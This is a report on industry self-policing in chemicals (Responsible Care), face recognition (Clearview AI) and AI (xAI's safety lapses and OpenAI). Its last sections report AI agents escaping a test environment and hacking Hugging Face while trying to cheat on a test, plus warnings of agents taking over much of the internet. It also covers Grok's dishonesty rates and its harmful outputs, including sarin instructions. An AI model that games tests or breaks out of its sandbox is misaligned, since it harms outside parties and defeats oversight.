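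This would be an odd success for a peer sanction, because the firms that accepted the industry's rules would have changed least. This is only a hypothesis, and to test it researchers would need to know whether inspections, lawsuits or protests shifted towards non-members after 1989.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more favourable result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants over the same years and 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

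In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members' plants may have been more dangerous to begin with. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran allowed for this with another instrument, the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules forced firms to control these pollutants anyway, so a firm with a large share had less to lose by joining. The controls, such as incinerators that clean the air leaving a plant, should have little effect on falls or explosions.

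After this adjustment, they estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. The estimated reduction was larger for accidents that involved leaks, fires or explosions, or violations related to the programme's codes. The effect on fatal accidents alone was not statistically significant.

The programme probably did prevent some accidents, but the 69% estimate may be much too high. It was significant only at the 10% level. It also implies that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. Members' plants may have been more hazardous, but that is a very large difference. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a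 year, less than a quarter of the reduction in their main result.

A programme can reduce accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that a company can prevent many accidents fairly cheaply if its senior managers pay attention to safety, and that it then saves on insurance and legal claims. Responsible Care got managers' attention by making chief executives sign the annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals involved, so a company might get little in return.

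Accidents also threaten the industry's shared reputation more than routine emissions do. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, thought Responsible Care could be more than the cheap publicity campaign that sceptics described, with pictures of dolphins swimming next to oil tankers. His reason was that a chemical company can't hide an explosion, and he quoted an executive who said the major companies had concluded they could not "advertise their way out of it". This argument is weaker for routine emissions, which most people never notice, and members' records on those were worse.

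### Less damage to other firms' share prices

Barnett and King tested directly whether Responsible Care protected the industry's name. They examined 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and measured how the share prices of other firms with chemical operations moved over the following five days. Their sample included 735 firms and excluded the Bhopal disaster.

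Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1%, apparently because investors had become more sensitive to chemical accidents. After Responsible Care began, the drop was negligible.

Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal explained little of the improvement, which suggests that investors had not simply stopped worrying as the disaster faded from memory. They also found that the improvement depended on which firm had the accident. Before 1990, an accident at an association member lowered other firms' stock returns by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. This difference disappeared after the programme began. A general return of confidence would not obviously have removed it.

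Members received no more protection than non-members when another firm had an accident. A chemical company could therefore stay out of the programme, pay nothing, and still suffer less from members' accidents. Barnett and King did not settle why firms kept paying for a benefit that outsiders shared. Olson's theory offers a partial answer, since the large, well-known companies that tended to join had enough at stake to pay for some of the benefit themselves.

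Barnett and King thought better communication was the most likely reason investors reacted less. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency response centre. If this is right, the programme could protect the industry's name whether or not its members became safer. But Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated. Investors may also have believed that members had become better at preventing accidents, and the accident study gives some support to that belief.

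A campaign group's survey casts doubt on how open the members of Responsible Care were. The industry had promoted the programme with the slogan "Don't trust us, track us". For *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante 1998), staff and volunteers of the Public Interest Research Groups telephoned 187 plants belonging to member companies and asked seven basic questions about their use of chemicals. Only 22% of the plants answered all seven, and at 39% the callers never reached anyone who could help. The survey included no plants outside the programme, so members may still have been more forthcoming than other companies. It also covered only the biggest polluters among members' plants, the ten with the largest toxic releases in each of 25 states.

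### Outside certification

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the result. The American association moved some way in this direction. From 1999 each member had to set itself at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress. In 2005 the association began requiring members to pass an independent audit, known as third-party certification.

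In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied accidents at 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in accidents after 2005 at facilities owned by Responsible Care members with the change at other firms' facilities over the same period. On average, third-party certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

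This result doesn't prove that the audits were useless. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. And if the programme had already prevented most accidents that better management could prevent, the auditors had less to fix.

Still, there is reason to expect little from certification, because it mainly covers a company's management system, meaning its procedures, training and record-keeping. A company can have excellent procedures for tracking its emissions and still emit a lot. Moffet and colleagues made a similar criticism of Canada's outside reviews, which assessed whether a company had a sound basis for its practices but did not measure its performance.

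Certification also needs to be backed by penalties. Barnett and King wrote that the programme's leadership changed after the period they studied, partly because researchers had found that the programme did not reduce members' pollution. They wrote that the association then disciplined some members for lax behaviour, but they did not name the companies or describe the penalties, so this is not evidence that any were expelled. It does suggest that outside researchers with public data could embarrass the association into being stricter with its members.

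### The effect on regulation

Lenox noted that the American association openly said it created Responsible Care partly to avoid costly government intervention. The association argued that an industry could cut pollution more cheaply by regulating itself. This could be true, and a company can sincerely want both fewer accidents and fewer laws.

The association's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its promise of openness. According to LaPlante, it sued the EPA to keep 152 chemicals off the agency's mandatory reporting list, and it opposed rules that would have made companies disclose which toxic chemicals they used. These disclosures would have helped outsiders tell careful members from careless ones. King and Lenox could do their study only because an earlier law, which the association had also opposed, made companies report their emissions.

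In Canada, Responsible Care seems to have improved the chemical industry's standing with the government more than with the public. Polls in 1999 still showed little confidence in chemical companies. But officials at the industry association said the programme had made the government more willing to accept voluntary commitments instead of regulation, for example on benzene emissions. Critics complained that the association also used the programme to argue against a stronger federal environmental law.

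If Responsible Care did delay stricter laws, comparing members with non-members would not show the effect. A law requiring every chemical plant to cut emissions would have applied to both groups, so delaying it would have left both dirtier without changing the gap between them.

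## What happened when the face recognition industry turned on Clearview AI?

In January 2020, *The New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI, a small New York company, had copied billions of photographs from the web and was selling police a search engine for faces. Several people in the industry strongly disapproved, and one competitor campaigned against it. Clearview's image collection has since grown more than twentyfold, and the limits the company accepted came from courts and regulators.

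### The norm that Clearview broke

Face recognition software converts a face into a set of numbers describing its geometry, then looks for similar sets in a database. Vendors usually sold only the software, and customers supplied the database. A police force might load its arrest photographs, and a casino the faces of people it had banned. A search could therefore find only people the customer had chosen to include.

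Clearview also supplied the database, which could include people who weren't suspects and hadn't agreed to be in it. A user uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the websites they came from. *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, noted that these results can reveal someone's identity, relationships, and political and religious affiliations.

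AnyVision, an Israeli competitor that later renamed itself Oosto, distinguished between checking for known threats and identifying unknown people. A shop or stadium needs only a short list to check whether a person on camera is a known threat, while police trying to identify a suspect from a picture could need a database of everyone on earth.

The norm against releasing face search tools was informal, and Clearview wasn't the only company to break it. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that Google had built a face search tool and decided not to release it. But PimEyes offered a web-wide face search to anyone who paid. Fortune (2021) reported that its owners had bought the technology from a Polish start-up in 2019 and declined to identify themselves.

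Clearview stood out because so many police forces used it. Axios' *Tech giants hammer facial recognition startup* (2020) put the number at more than 600 law enforcement agencies. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told CBS that only law enforcement used the product, but later that month BuzzFeed News reported that more than 2,200 public and private organisations had used it, including Macy's, Walmart and the NBA.

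### How the industry and the platforms reacted

The Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade association with more than 1,000 members, defended face recognition in general. SIA's *At House Committee Hearing, SIA Shares How Effective and Responsible Use* (2020) describes testimony that its lobbyist Jake Parker gave to Congress on 15 January 2020, days before the Clearview story broke. In February, New Jersey legislators were discussing a bill that would have made police hold public hearings before using the technology. Drake Jamali, also of SIA, told them that face recognition had helped to identify 9,000 missing children, and asked for more study before any restrictions. The state's attorney general had recently asked police to stop using Clearview, but Biometric Update's *SIA testifies to lawmakers as fallout for police from Clearview AI* records no criticism of the company from Jamali.

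Web platforms objected much more quickly. In January 2020, Twitter demanded in a letter that Clearview stop collecting pictures and delete those it had. YouTube sent a similar letter on 4 February, and Venmo, a payment service, announced one the next day (O'Brien, 2020, *YouTube, Venmo demand AI firm stop taking facial data from sites*). Alex Joseph of YouTube and Justin Higgs of Venmo said Clearview had broken their companies' terms of service. Facebook and LinkedIn also sent letters. These companies were sources of Clearview's pictures, so their demands were closer to a supplier's refusal than to criticism from a rival vendor.

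The letters had little force because websites can't easily withhold pictures that anyone can see. Ton-That claimed a First Amendment right to collect public images. In January 2024, Biometric Update's *Regulatory dust settles around Clearview, leaving one big facial recognition market* described another defence, that Clearview had never agreed to the platforms' terms because it had scraped them without creating accounts. An American judge had recently accepted similar reasoning in a case about Bright Data, which collected data from Facebook and Instagram without logging in.

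Apple went further and disabled Clearview's iPhone app at the end of February 2020, but its complaint was about distribution. Clearview had given customers the app through a programme that Apple reserves for companies' internal software. BuzzFeed News noted that Apple had penalised Facebook and Google for misusing the same programme. Clearview's customers could still search using its Android and desktop versions.

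Complaints from other people in the industry reached the press in October 2021, when Caroline Haskins of *Business Insider* attended Connect:ID, an industry conference. A government contractor called Clearview "creepy" and was alarmed by reports of its ties to the far right. Another attendee called it the worst company in the business. Techdirt's *Clearview Is So Toxic Even Other Surveillance Tech Purveyors Want Nothing* relayed these remarks without naming either speaker. Anonymous gossip is good evidence of what people think, but it does little harm to the company it targets.

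AnyVision was the only vendor to mount a public campaign. In September 2021 it published an open letter to Fraser Sampson, the British commissioner who oversaw police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras. In the letter, chief executive Avi Golan argued that vendors should give police an "empty database", which each force would fill with known felons, missing persons and other people it had reason to look for. He did not name Clearview, but he criticised companies that had scraped billions of photos.

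In November, after Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview to delete Australians' data, Golan endorsed the decision and called scraping "a serious violation of the right to privacy". Biometric Update's *Oosto backs call for scraped biometrics deletion; Clearview fires back* includes Ton-That's reply. He accepted short watchlists for live cameras, which Clearview did not sell, but said investigators working after a crime needed large datasets. Golan attacked Clearview again in February 2022, when a leaked presentation showed that it wanted private customers and 100 billion images.

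No association is publicly known to have expelled Clearview or refused to admit it, and press coverage does not establish whether it belonged to one. Techdirt's *Controversial Facial Recognition Company Calls Out Clearview, Demands It Ditch Its Database* seems to overstate the break in saying that the industry appeared to have "cut ties" with the company. Ton-That and Clearview's vice president of federal sales both spoke at the conference where people complained to Haskins. In November 2023, the Senate's majority leader invited Ton-That to a closed forum on AI policy, over the objections of digital rights groups (Biometric Update's *AI Insight Forum draws flak with Clearview invitation*).

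### What the critics stood to gain

Oosto had faced a surveillance scandal of its own after journalists reported that the Israeli military used Oosto's technology to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. An audit for Microsoft, then an investor, found that the technology did not power the mass surveillance programme described in the press. In Texas, schools had used Oosto's software to look for people on lists the schools had made. One seven-day test produced 164,000 detections, with as many as 1,100 for a single student. Giving customers an empty database limits whom they can find, but they can still track those people this closely.

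The proposed rule would also have required no change to Oosto's product, because the company already shipped its software without faces, while Clearview would have lost its main selling point. Techdirt suspected that Oosto wanted to shut Clearview out of government contracts in several countries. This resembles the strategy of raising rivals' costs, though Salop and Scheffman's model assumes a dominant firm and neither company dominated the market.

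Oosto's safety arguments still hold up fairly well. In February 2022 it pointed out that a company such as Uber only needs to check that customers are who they claim to be, which means comparing two pictures, perhaps a selfie and an identity card. Clearview's product compares one face with billions, which would let a business identify people who had never dealt with it. Oosto likened this to giving private citizens an atomic bomb, according to ID Tech Wire. That comparison is overblown, but the distinction between the two uses is sound regardless of who makes it. Golan also objected to scraped databases when only police used them, although police use was less of a threat to Oosto's private-sector business.

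Other vendors worried that legislators would ban the technology for everyone. AnyVision complained in its letter that scraping had "damaged public trust" in face recognition. In June 2020 members of Congress proposed a moratorium that would have blocked most federal use of the technology and pressed states to follow. SIA opposed the bill (Security Today, *Security Industry Association Strongly Opposes the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium*, 2020) and was still campaigning against a moratorium a year later.

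Oosto responded to this threat by distancing itself from Clearview. SIA tried to protect the whole industry's reputation by talking about missing children and proposing safeguards, such as tests for bias. Attacking Clearview might have helped legislators distinguish careful vendors from careless ones, but it would also have drawn attention to the most alarming use of its members' technology. Some of the technology's defenders took Clearview's side. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said the Australian order had serious implications for any organisation that used biometrics.

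### Growth under criticism

| Date | Images in Clearview's database | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | About 3 billion | Platforms demand that Clearview stop |
| November 2021 | More than 10 billion | Oosto endorses Australia's deletion order |
| March 2022 | 20 billion | Oosto has just attacked Clearview's plans for private customers |
| March 2025 | More than 60 billion | A judge approves a settlement with people in the database |
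| Late 2026 | More than 70 billion | Clearview is contesting a British fine |

Biometric Update reported the 2022 figure, and the National Law Review reported the 2025 one. The latest figure comes from Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*. The figures originate with Clearview, which has an interest in sounding large, and they count images rather than people. Even so, Clearview kept advertising a growing database, which it would not have done if it were giving up scraping.

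Clearview lost some customers at first because of the scandal. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, had paid $25,000 for three employees to use it for a year. They cut ties in 2020 after they couldn't find out enough about how the company had used its technology to meet their own audit rules. Toronto's police chief ordered officers to stop using it. Investors' money and government contracts later "dried up during the litigation", according to a court memo that Biometric Update quoted. None of these accounts mentions other vendors' opinions.

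By January 2024 Ton-That was saying that sales to state, local and federal agencies were growing quickly. In September 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded Clearview a $9.2 million contract, Biometric Update reported. That was about 370 times what Raleigh had paid. By February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection was building Clearview into its intelligence work, and Army special forces renewed their contract that month. In June the State Department moved to buy licences for the Colombian police.

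The Bureau of Indian Affairs then sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations, without inviting competing bids. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the bureau had already been using the product for months. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, also described an experimental Clearview tool that could start from a face and automatically research the person's background and associates.

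Clearview's revenue is not public. During settlement talks, it gave its accounts in confidence to a mediator and the opposing lawyers, and they put its value at about $225 million in January 2024. The mediator, a retired judge, said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars.

### What the law changed

The clearest change in Clearview's conduct was that it stopped serving private companies, and a lawsuit is a better explanation for this than criticism. An Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, lets people sue companies that take their face or fingerprint data without consent. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, which could bankrupt a company with millions of Illinois residents in its database.

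Clearview suspended its private contracts in 2020 to avoid a court order, according to ID Tech Wire. By November 2021 it had committed to selling only to law enforcement. But three months later the leaked presentation showed that it hoped to work with companies like Airbnb and Uber. Golan called this "a dangerous escalation", but there is no sign that Clearview changed its plans in response. In May 2022 Clearview settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and accepted a permanent injunction. The injunction barred it from giving private parties access to the database except in compliance with the Illinois law, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. Since then its customers have been government agencies and their contractors.

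When new privacy laws required it, Clearview extended the opt-out to other states, including California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there. New York had no such law by July 2026, and Clearview had not offered its residents an opt-out. Vendors' disapproval was presumably the same in all these states, which suggests that Clearview was responding to the laws rather than to the vendors.

A separate class action, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, has achieved less. Under a settlement that a judge approved in March 2025, class members would have received the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, paid from a sale or stock market listing, or from 17% of revenue over a set period. The stake was worth about $52 million at the company's January 2024 valuation. Two members objected that this tied the victims' compensation to the growth of the business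 they were suing.

In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the settlement for a different reason. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each and people in most other states one, but nobody had separately represented the second group. The settlement placed no new limits on scraping or sales, and the court saw no inherent problem with that. The court thought Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business model, and that a trial might leave nothing to pay the class.

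Regulators abroad shut Clearview out of several markets but had much less success getting it to delete images. In July 2020 it stopped serving the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, its last Canadian client, because of an investigation by privacy commissioners, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Clearview AI revelations spark* (2020). Ton-That said in 2024 that the company had no plans to enter Europe or set up in Britain, Australia or Canada.

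Australia's deletion order appeared to have had no effect by February 2022. Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million, and Clearview replied that it had no customers in either country, according to Biometric Update. Italy's regulator was still trying to collect in April 2025. In October 2025, a tribunal in Britain reinstated a £7.5 million fine. A year later, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview was still contesting the fine and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business.

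A regulator can fine a company anywhere, but collecting the fine is hard if the company has no local offices, customers or bank accounts. Deletion orders are also hard to carry out because a scraped photograph does not show where its subject lives. Clearview might have to either leave many foreigners in the database or remove far more people than an order covers.

Clearview changed only whom it served, and pressure from competitors doesn't seem to have been the cause. Oosto praised the Australian order after the regulator had issued it, and the lawsuits in the United States followed the newspaper exposé. Total risk may not have fallen much, because a private buyer who can no longer use Clearview can pay PimEyes, and by November 2022 other sellers of face searches were entering the market (*Biometric Update's Complaint filed against PimEyes in UK*). The injunction probably still did some good,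 since it kept the largest known database away from shops and landlords.

### Why police could ignore the vendors

Police bought Clearview's product for the same database that other vendors objected to. If a force has pictures of 100 unknown suspects, its own arrest photographs might include 30 of them and Clearview's database 70. A detective who switches to Clearview could then identify up to 40 more people, whatever competitors say about the company. Oosto's criticism may even have reminded some detectives of what Oosto's own product could not do.

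Many buyers also rejected the idea that Clearview was reckless. Ton-That argued that a large database prevents wrongful arrests, because the right person is more likely to be in it. This is only partly true, since a larger database also contains more people who look like the suspect. The American judge who approved the class settlement worried about excessive surveillance and racial inequity, but also noted that the database had helped to solve crimes and clear innocent people.

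Police did respond to people with power over them, such as a state attorney general, a police chief or an auditor. Vendors had no such power, and they didn't control anything Clearview needed. The chemical manufacturers could cut off a distributor's supplies, but Clearview got its pictures from the open web and had written its own software. A vendor could refuse to sell face recognition to police, as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did from June 2020, at least for a time, over concerns about police use of the technology. That left more of the market to companies that cared less about their reputation.

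Oosto was more vulnerable to outside opinion than Clearview. It sold to well-known retailers, hotels and banks, and Microsoft was an investor. Microsoft sold its stake in 2020, even though the audit had not confirmed the West Bank reports. By late 2021 the company had taken the name Oosto and, according to Techdirt, had dropped some of its more troubling deployments. Clearview's customers are now government agencies, which don't lose sales when the public dislikes one of their suppliers.

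## Do AI companies punish a reckless rival, or match it?

xAI had more reason than Clearview to care what its industry thought. It hires from the same small pool of researchers as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it sells to businesses as well as to users of Musk's social network, X. If criticism from competitors can restrain an AI company, there should be some sign of it at xAI.

### Grok 4 and the missing card

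On 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the following day. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that Musk and his team did not mention the posts in their hour-long demonstration. Musk had said separately that the chatbot was "too eager to please" and that the company would fix the problem.

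xAI later apologised. An older version of Grok had written the posts, but the company soon found related problems in Grok 4, as Nolan reported. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the new wording.

Barak, at OpenAI, and Marks, at Anthropic, complained about more than the missing system card. Barak called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". According to Al-Sibai, he said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" amplified the worst problems of emotional dependence on chatbots. Marks wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

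There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic, the two researchers' employers, said anything. Nolan and Al-Sibai both covered the dispute, and neither quotes a statement from either company. The researchers also didn't propose a penalty in the posts those articles quote. xAI faced embarrassment among AI researchers but no other consequences from its competitors.

### What xAI published afterwards

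xAI published its first model card, another name for a system card, on 20 August 2025, six weeks after releasing Grok 4. The results in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) show why people had wanted to see one. On a test of practical virology, where human experts score 22%, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version. xAI said it had responded with filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. It also reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of plainly harmful requests, even when users tried to trick it, though it carried out 14% of the harmful tasks in a test of AI agents.

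The same day, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In MASK, testers first question a model in a situation that pressures it to lie, such as playing a zoo's marketing assistant when a tourist asks about living woolly mammoths. They then ask the same question neutrally and check whether the two answers conflict. Grok 4, xAI's current model at the time, already met the MASK limit, with a dishonesty rate of 43%.

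A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which did not meet the framework's honesty standard. Its dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog. xAI said the model was for coding and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, but the framework made no exception for either. The post also argued that MASK has little to do with the risk of losing control of an AI, because a model with goals of its own could behave honestly until it had a chance to act on them. If that is right, meeting the standard would not have made anyone much safer.

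The post's evidence on safeguards is more favourable to xAI. According to the post, Grok 4 had no meaningful protection at launch and, a week after the card came out, still answered a direct request for instructions on making sarin. By early September it refused. Simple tests like this can't show whether a persistent user could get round the new filters, but xAI had fixed a version of the problem Barak complained about.

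Criticism from competitors' researchers may have decided what xAI fixed first. The timing fits, and xAI was changing an established habit, since it had released earlier versions of Grok without safety reports too. But it also had other reasons to publish. It had promised in a draft framework to publish an updated one within three months, and by August the update was about three months late. New European duties for developers of general-purpose AI had also taken effect on 2 August, which gave xAI a legal reason to publish something by then, and it noted in the card that Grok 4 was available to customers in the EU.

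The law is an even better explanation for what came later:

| Date | What xAI did | Outside pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Published its first model card and a framework | Researchers' criticism, press coverage, new EU duties |
| 31 December 2025 | Published a new framework | California's disclosure law took effect the next day |
| 14 January 2026 | Restricted sexualised images of real people | Governments, and senators' appeal to the app stores |
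| 30 June 2026 | Rewrote the framework | EU enforcement powers were due in August |

xAI stated in the December document that it complied with California's law. For the June version, xAI (2026) borrowed its terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That version is in some ways broader, covering manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But its section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable contains no numerical limits, so it would be harder to catch xAI breaking it.

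Publishing model cards became routine for xAI for a while. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September, described tests xAI had run before release, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered both misuse and loss of control. The card for Grok 4.5 had a different purpose. SpaceXAI, the name under which xAI now trades, wrote that the card was mainly meant to detail the model's capabilities and show where it was most useful.

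### The sexualised images

The second scandal was much worse. xAI launched an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in 2025, and in late December Grok began granting large numbers of requests to alter other people's photographs. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk had marketed Grok as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards, and that Grok's images spread easily because they were public. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports that Grok produced around 3 million sexualised images without the subjects' consent between 29 December and 9 January, about 23,000 of which probably depicted children. The figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

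Competitors responded mainly by changing their own products. OpenAI and Google strengthened the protections on their image tools to avoid becoming "the next Grok", according to *OpenAI and Google Take Steps to Avoid Abusive AI Imagery*. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that people could misuse those tools in the same way with a bit more effort. The changes improved safety without requiring anyone to punish xAI. A company with doubts about its own image generator would also have reason to keep quiet about xAI's.

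xAI was under pressure from people with more power over it. Officials in several countries objected, and the European Commission could have fined X up to 6% of its annual revenue. On 9 January three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores and to reply by 23 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google*. Google was an awkward choice of enforcer, because it makes Gemini, a direct competitor of Grok. If it had removed the apps, it could have been enforcing its rules, helping its own chatbot, or both.

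xAI limited image editing that week and went further on 14 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including those who paid. X also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal, as Futurism recorded. That wording is revealing. A company that had accepted the norm would have had no reason to vary the second rule from country to country.

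Six months after the scandal began, the fix was still incomplete. In June 2026, WIRED found that Grok was hosting sexualised fake videos of famous women. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused WIRED's requests, while Gemini refused one and accepted another. Competitors had shown that stricter filters were feasible, but xAI had not adopted them.

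In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one former employee said that colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. Another claimed that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Former employees may have grudges, and "zero" seems exaggerated, since xAI added filters in 2025. But if Musk did see safeguards as censorship, criticism from companies that used more of them was unlikely to shame him.

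### Was xAI excluded from anything?

The Frontier Model Forum was the obvious group from which to exclude xAI, since its six members include xAI's main American competitors. The Forum says applicants must show that they can build or deploy frontier models, which it defines as those that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. xAI would almost certainly meet that requirement. Applicants must also publicly acknowledge the risks of these models, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and support outside evaluations and safety research.

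Before August 2025, xAI had only a draft framework. After that, it could have met the Forum's documentation requirements, though the Forum could reasonably have asked why xAI began selling Grok Code Fast 1 when the model exceeded the company's own limit. There is still no public sign that xAI applied. Absence can be temporary, as Meta was also missing when the Forum began in July 2023, according to Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse*, and joined ten months later along with Amazon. The Forum's news lists no new members since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*.

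If xAI did join, the Forum would also struggle to discipline it, because the Forum's membership rules and annual report mention no fines, suspensions or expulsions. So the Forum has more leverage over applicants than over members, and a reckless company doesn't have to apply.

A company outside the Forum does not receive the information that members share confidentially, but it can read most of the Forum's advice. In late 2026, for example, the Forum published a method for rating *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes scores for how much capability a trick unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it covers, and how easy it is to find and use. Anyone can apply the method, and outside organisations had until 21 December to comment on it. In its December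 2025 framework, xAI (2025) had already cited the Forum's practices for *red-teaming*, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but the June version dropped the reference.

This openness weakens ostracism, but it is probably good for safety. If the Forum had withheld its testing methods from xAI as punishment, Grok's tests might have been worse.

Meanwhile, two members of the Forum became large customers of xAI's parent company. *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (IBTimes UK, 2026) put Anthropic's payments for computing power at $1.25 billion a month and Google's at $920 million, or about $26 billion a year together. Google's agreement runs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to *Google follows Anthropic in signing a compute deal with SpaceX* (Peters, 2026), so it is worth about $30 billion. Google called it a "short-term" way to meet demand for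 its business AI service.

These contracts are close to the opposite of ostracism, since SpaceX can spend the money on Grok. Their effect on safety is less clear. SpaceX can't train Grok on computers that Anthropic is using, so if xAI is reckless, the Anthropic deal might improve safety by slowing xAI down. But Google said it made its deal because it needed computing power, and any such safety benefit would be unintended.

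Microsoft, another member of the Forum, sells access to Grok 4 on its Azure cloud service. On its product page, *Grok 4*, Microsoft warns that its own tests found the model "less aligned" than others it offered, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. This is arguably more useful than criticism in a researcher's post, because it comes from the company, rests on tests, and reaches customers when they are choosing a model, though Microsoft still earns money when they choose Grok.

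In July 2026 xAI joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group separate from the Forum. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, launched the alliance to share open cybersecurity tools and to argue against restrictions on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists SpaceXAI among the first partners, along with Amazon and Microsoft. xAI had released the code of its programming agent and planned to release the weights of Grok models. The announcement set no conditions on how partners test their own models.

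Some companies were left out of the alliance or chose not to join. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three best known for closed models, were absent. The split follows business models fairly closely. Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips, while free models put pressure on the prices of companies that sell access to closed ones, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed. xAI's safety record seems to have played no part on either side. When an industry has several such groups, a company that one rejects can join another and still call itself responsible.

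Former employees of a competitor came closest to threatening xAI's finances. Before SpaceX went public in June 2026, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, co-wrote a letter arguing that xAI's safety record could complicate how investors viewed SpaceX. *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s* put the planned share sale at up to $75 billion, and the listing went ahead after the letter.

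### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it is an established company whose failure directly harmed another firm. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to an open Chinese model. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own model was responsible, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

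Nobody in the industry is known to have shunned OpenAI. That weekend OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, alongside many of the companies that founded Nvidia's alliance. Nvidia then used the attack to argue for open models, but in its announcement it blamed the closed tools that had refused to help Hugging Face and didn't mention OpenAI. It might have left OpenAI out because OpenAI is a major buyer of its chips.

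Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned OpenAI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* but called it a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He also warned that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

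Marks's language changed in the same way. In 2025 he named xAI and called it reckless. In September 2026, again speaking for himself, he said that models "from multiple developers", one of which was his employer, had hacked into real companies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

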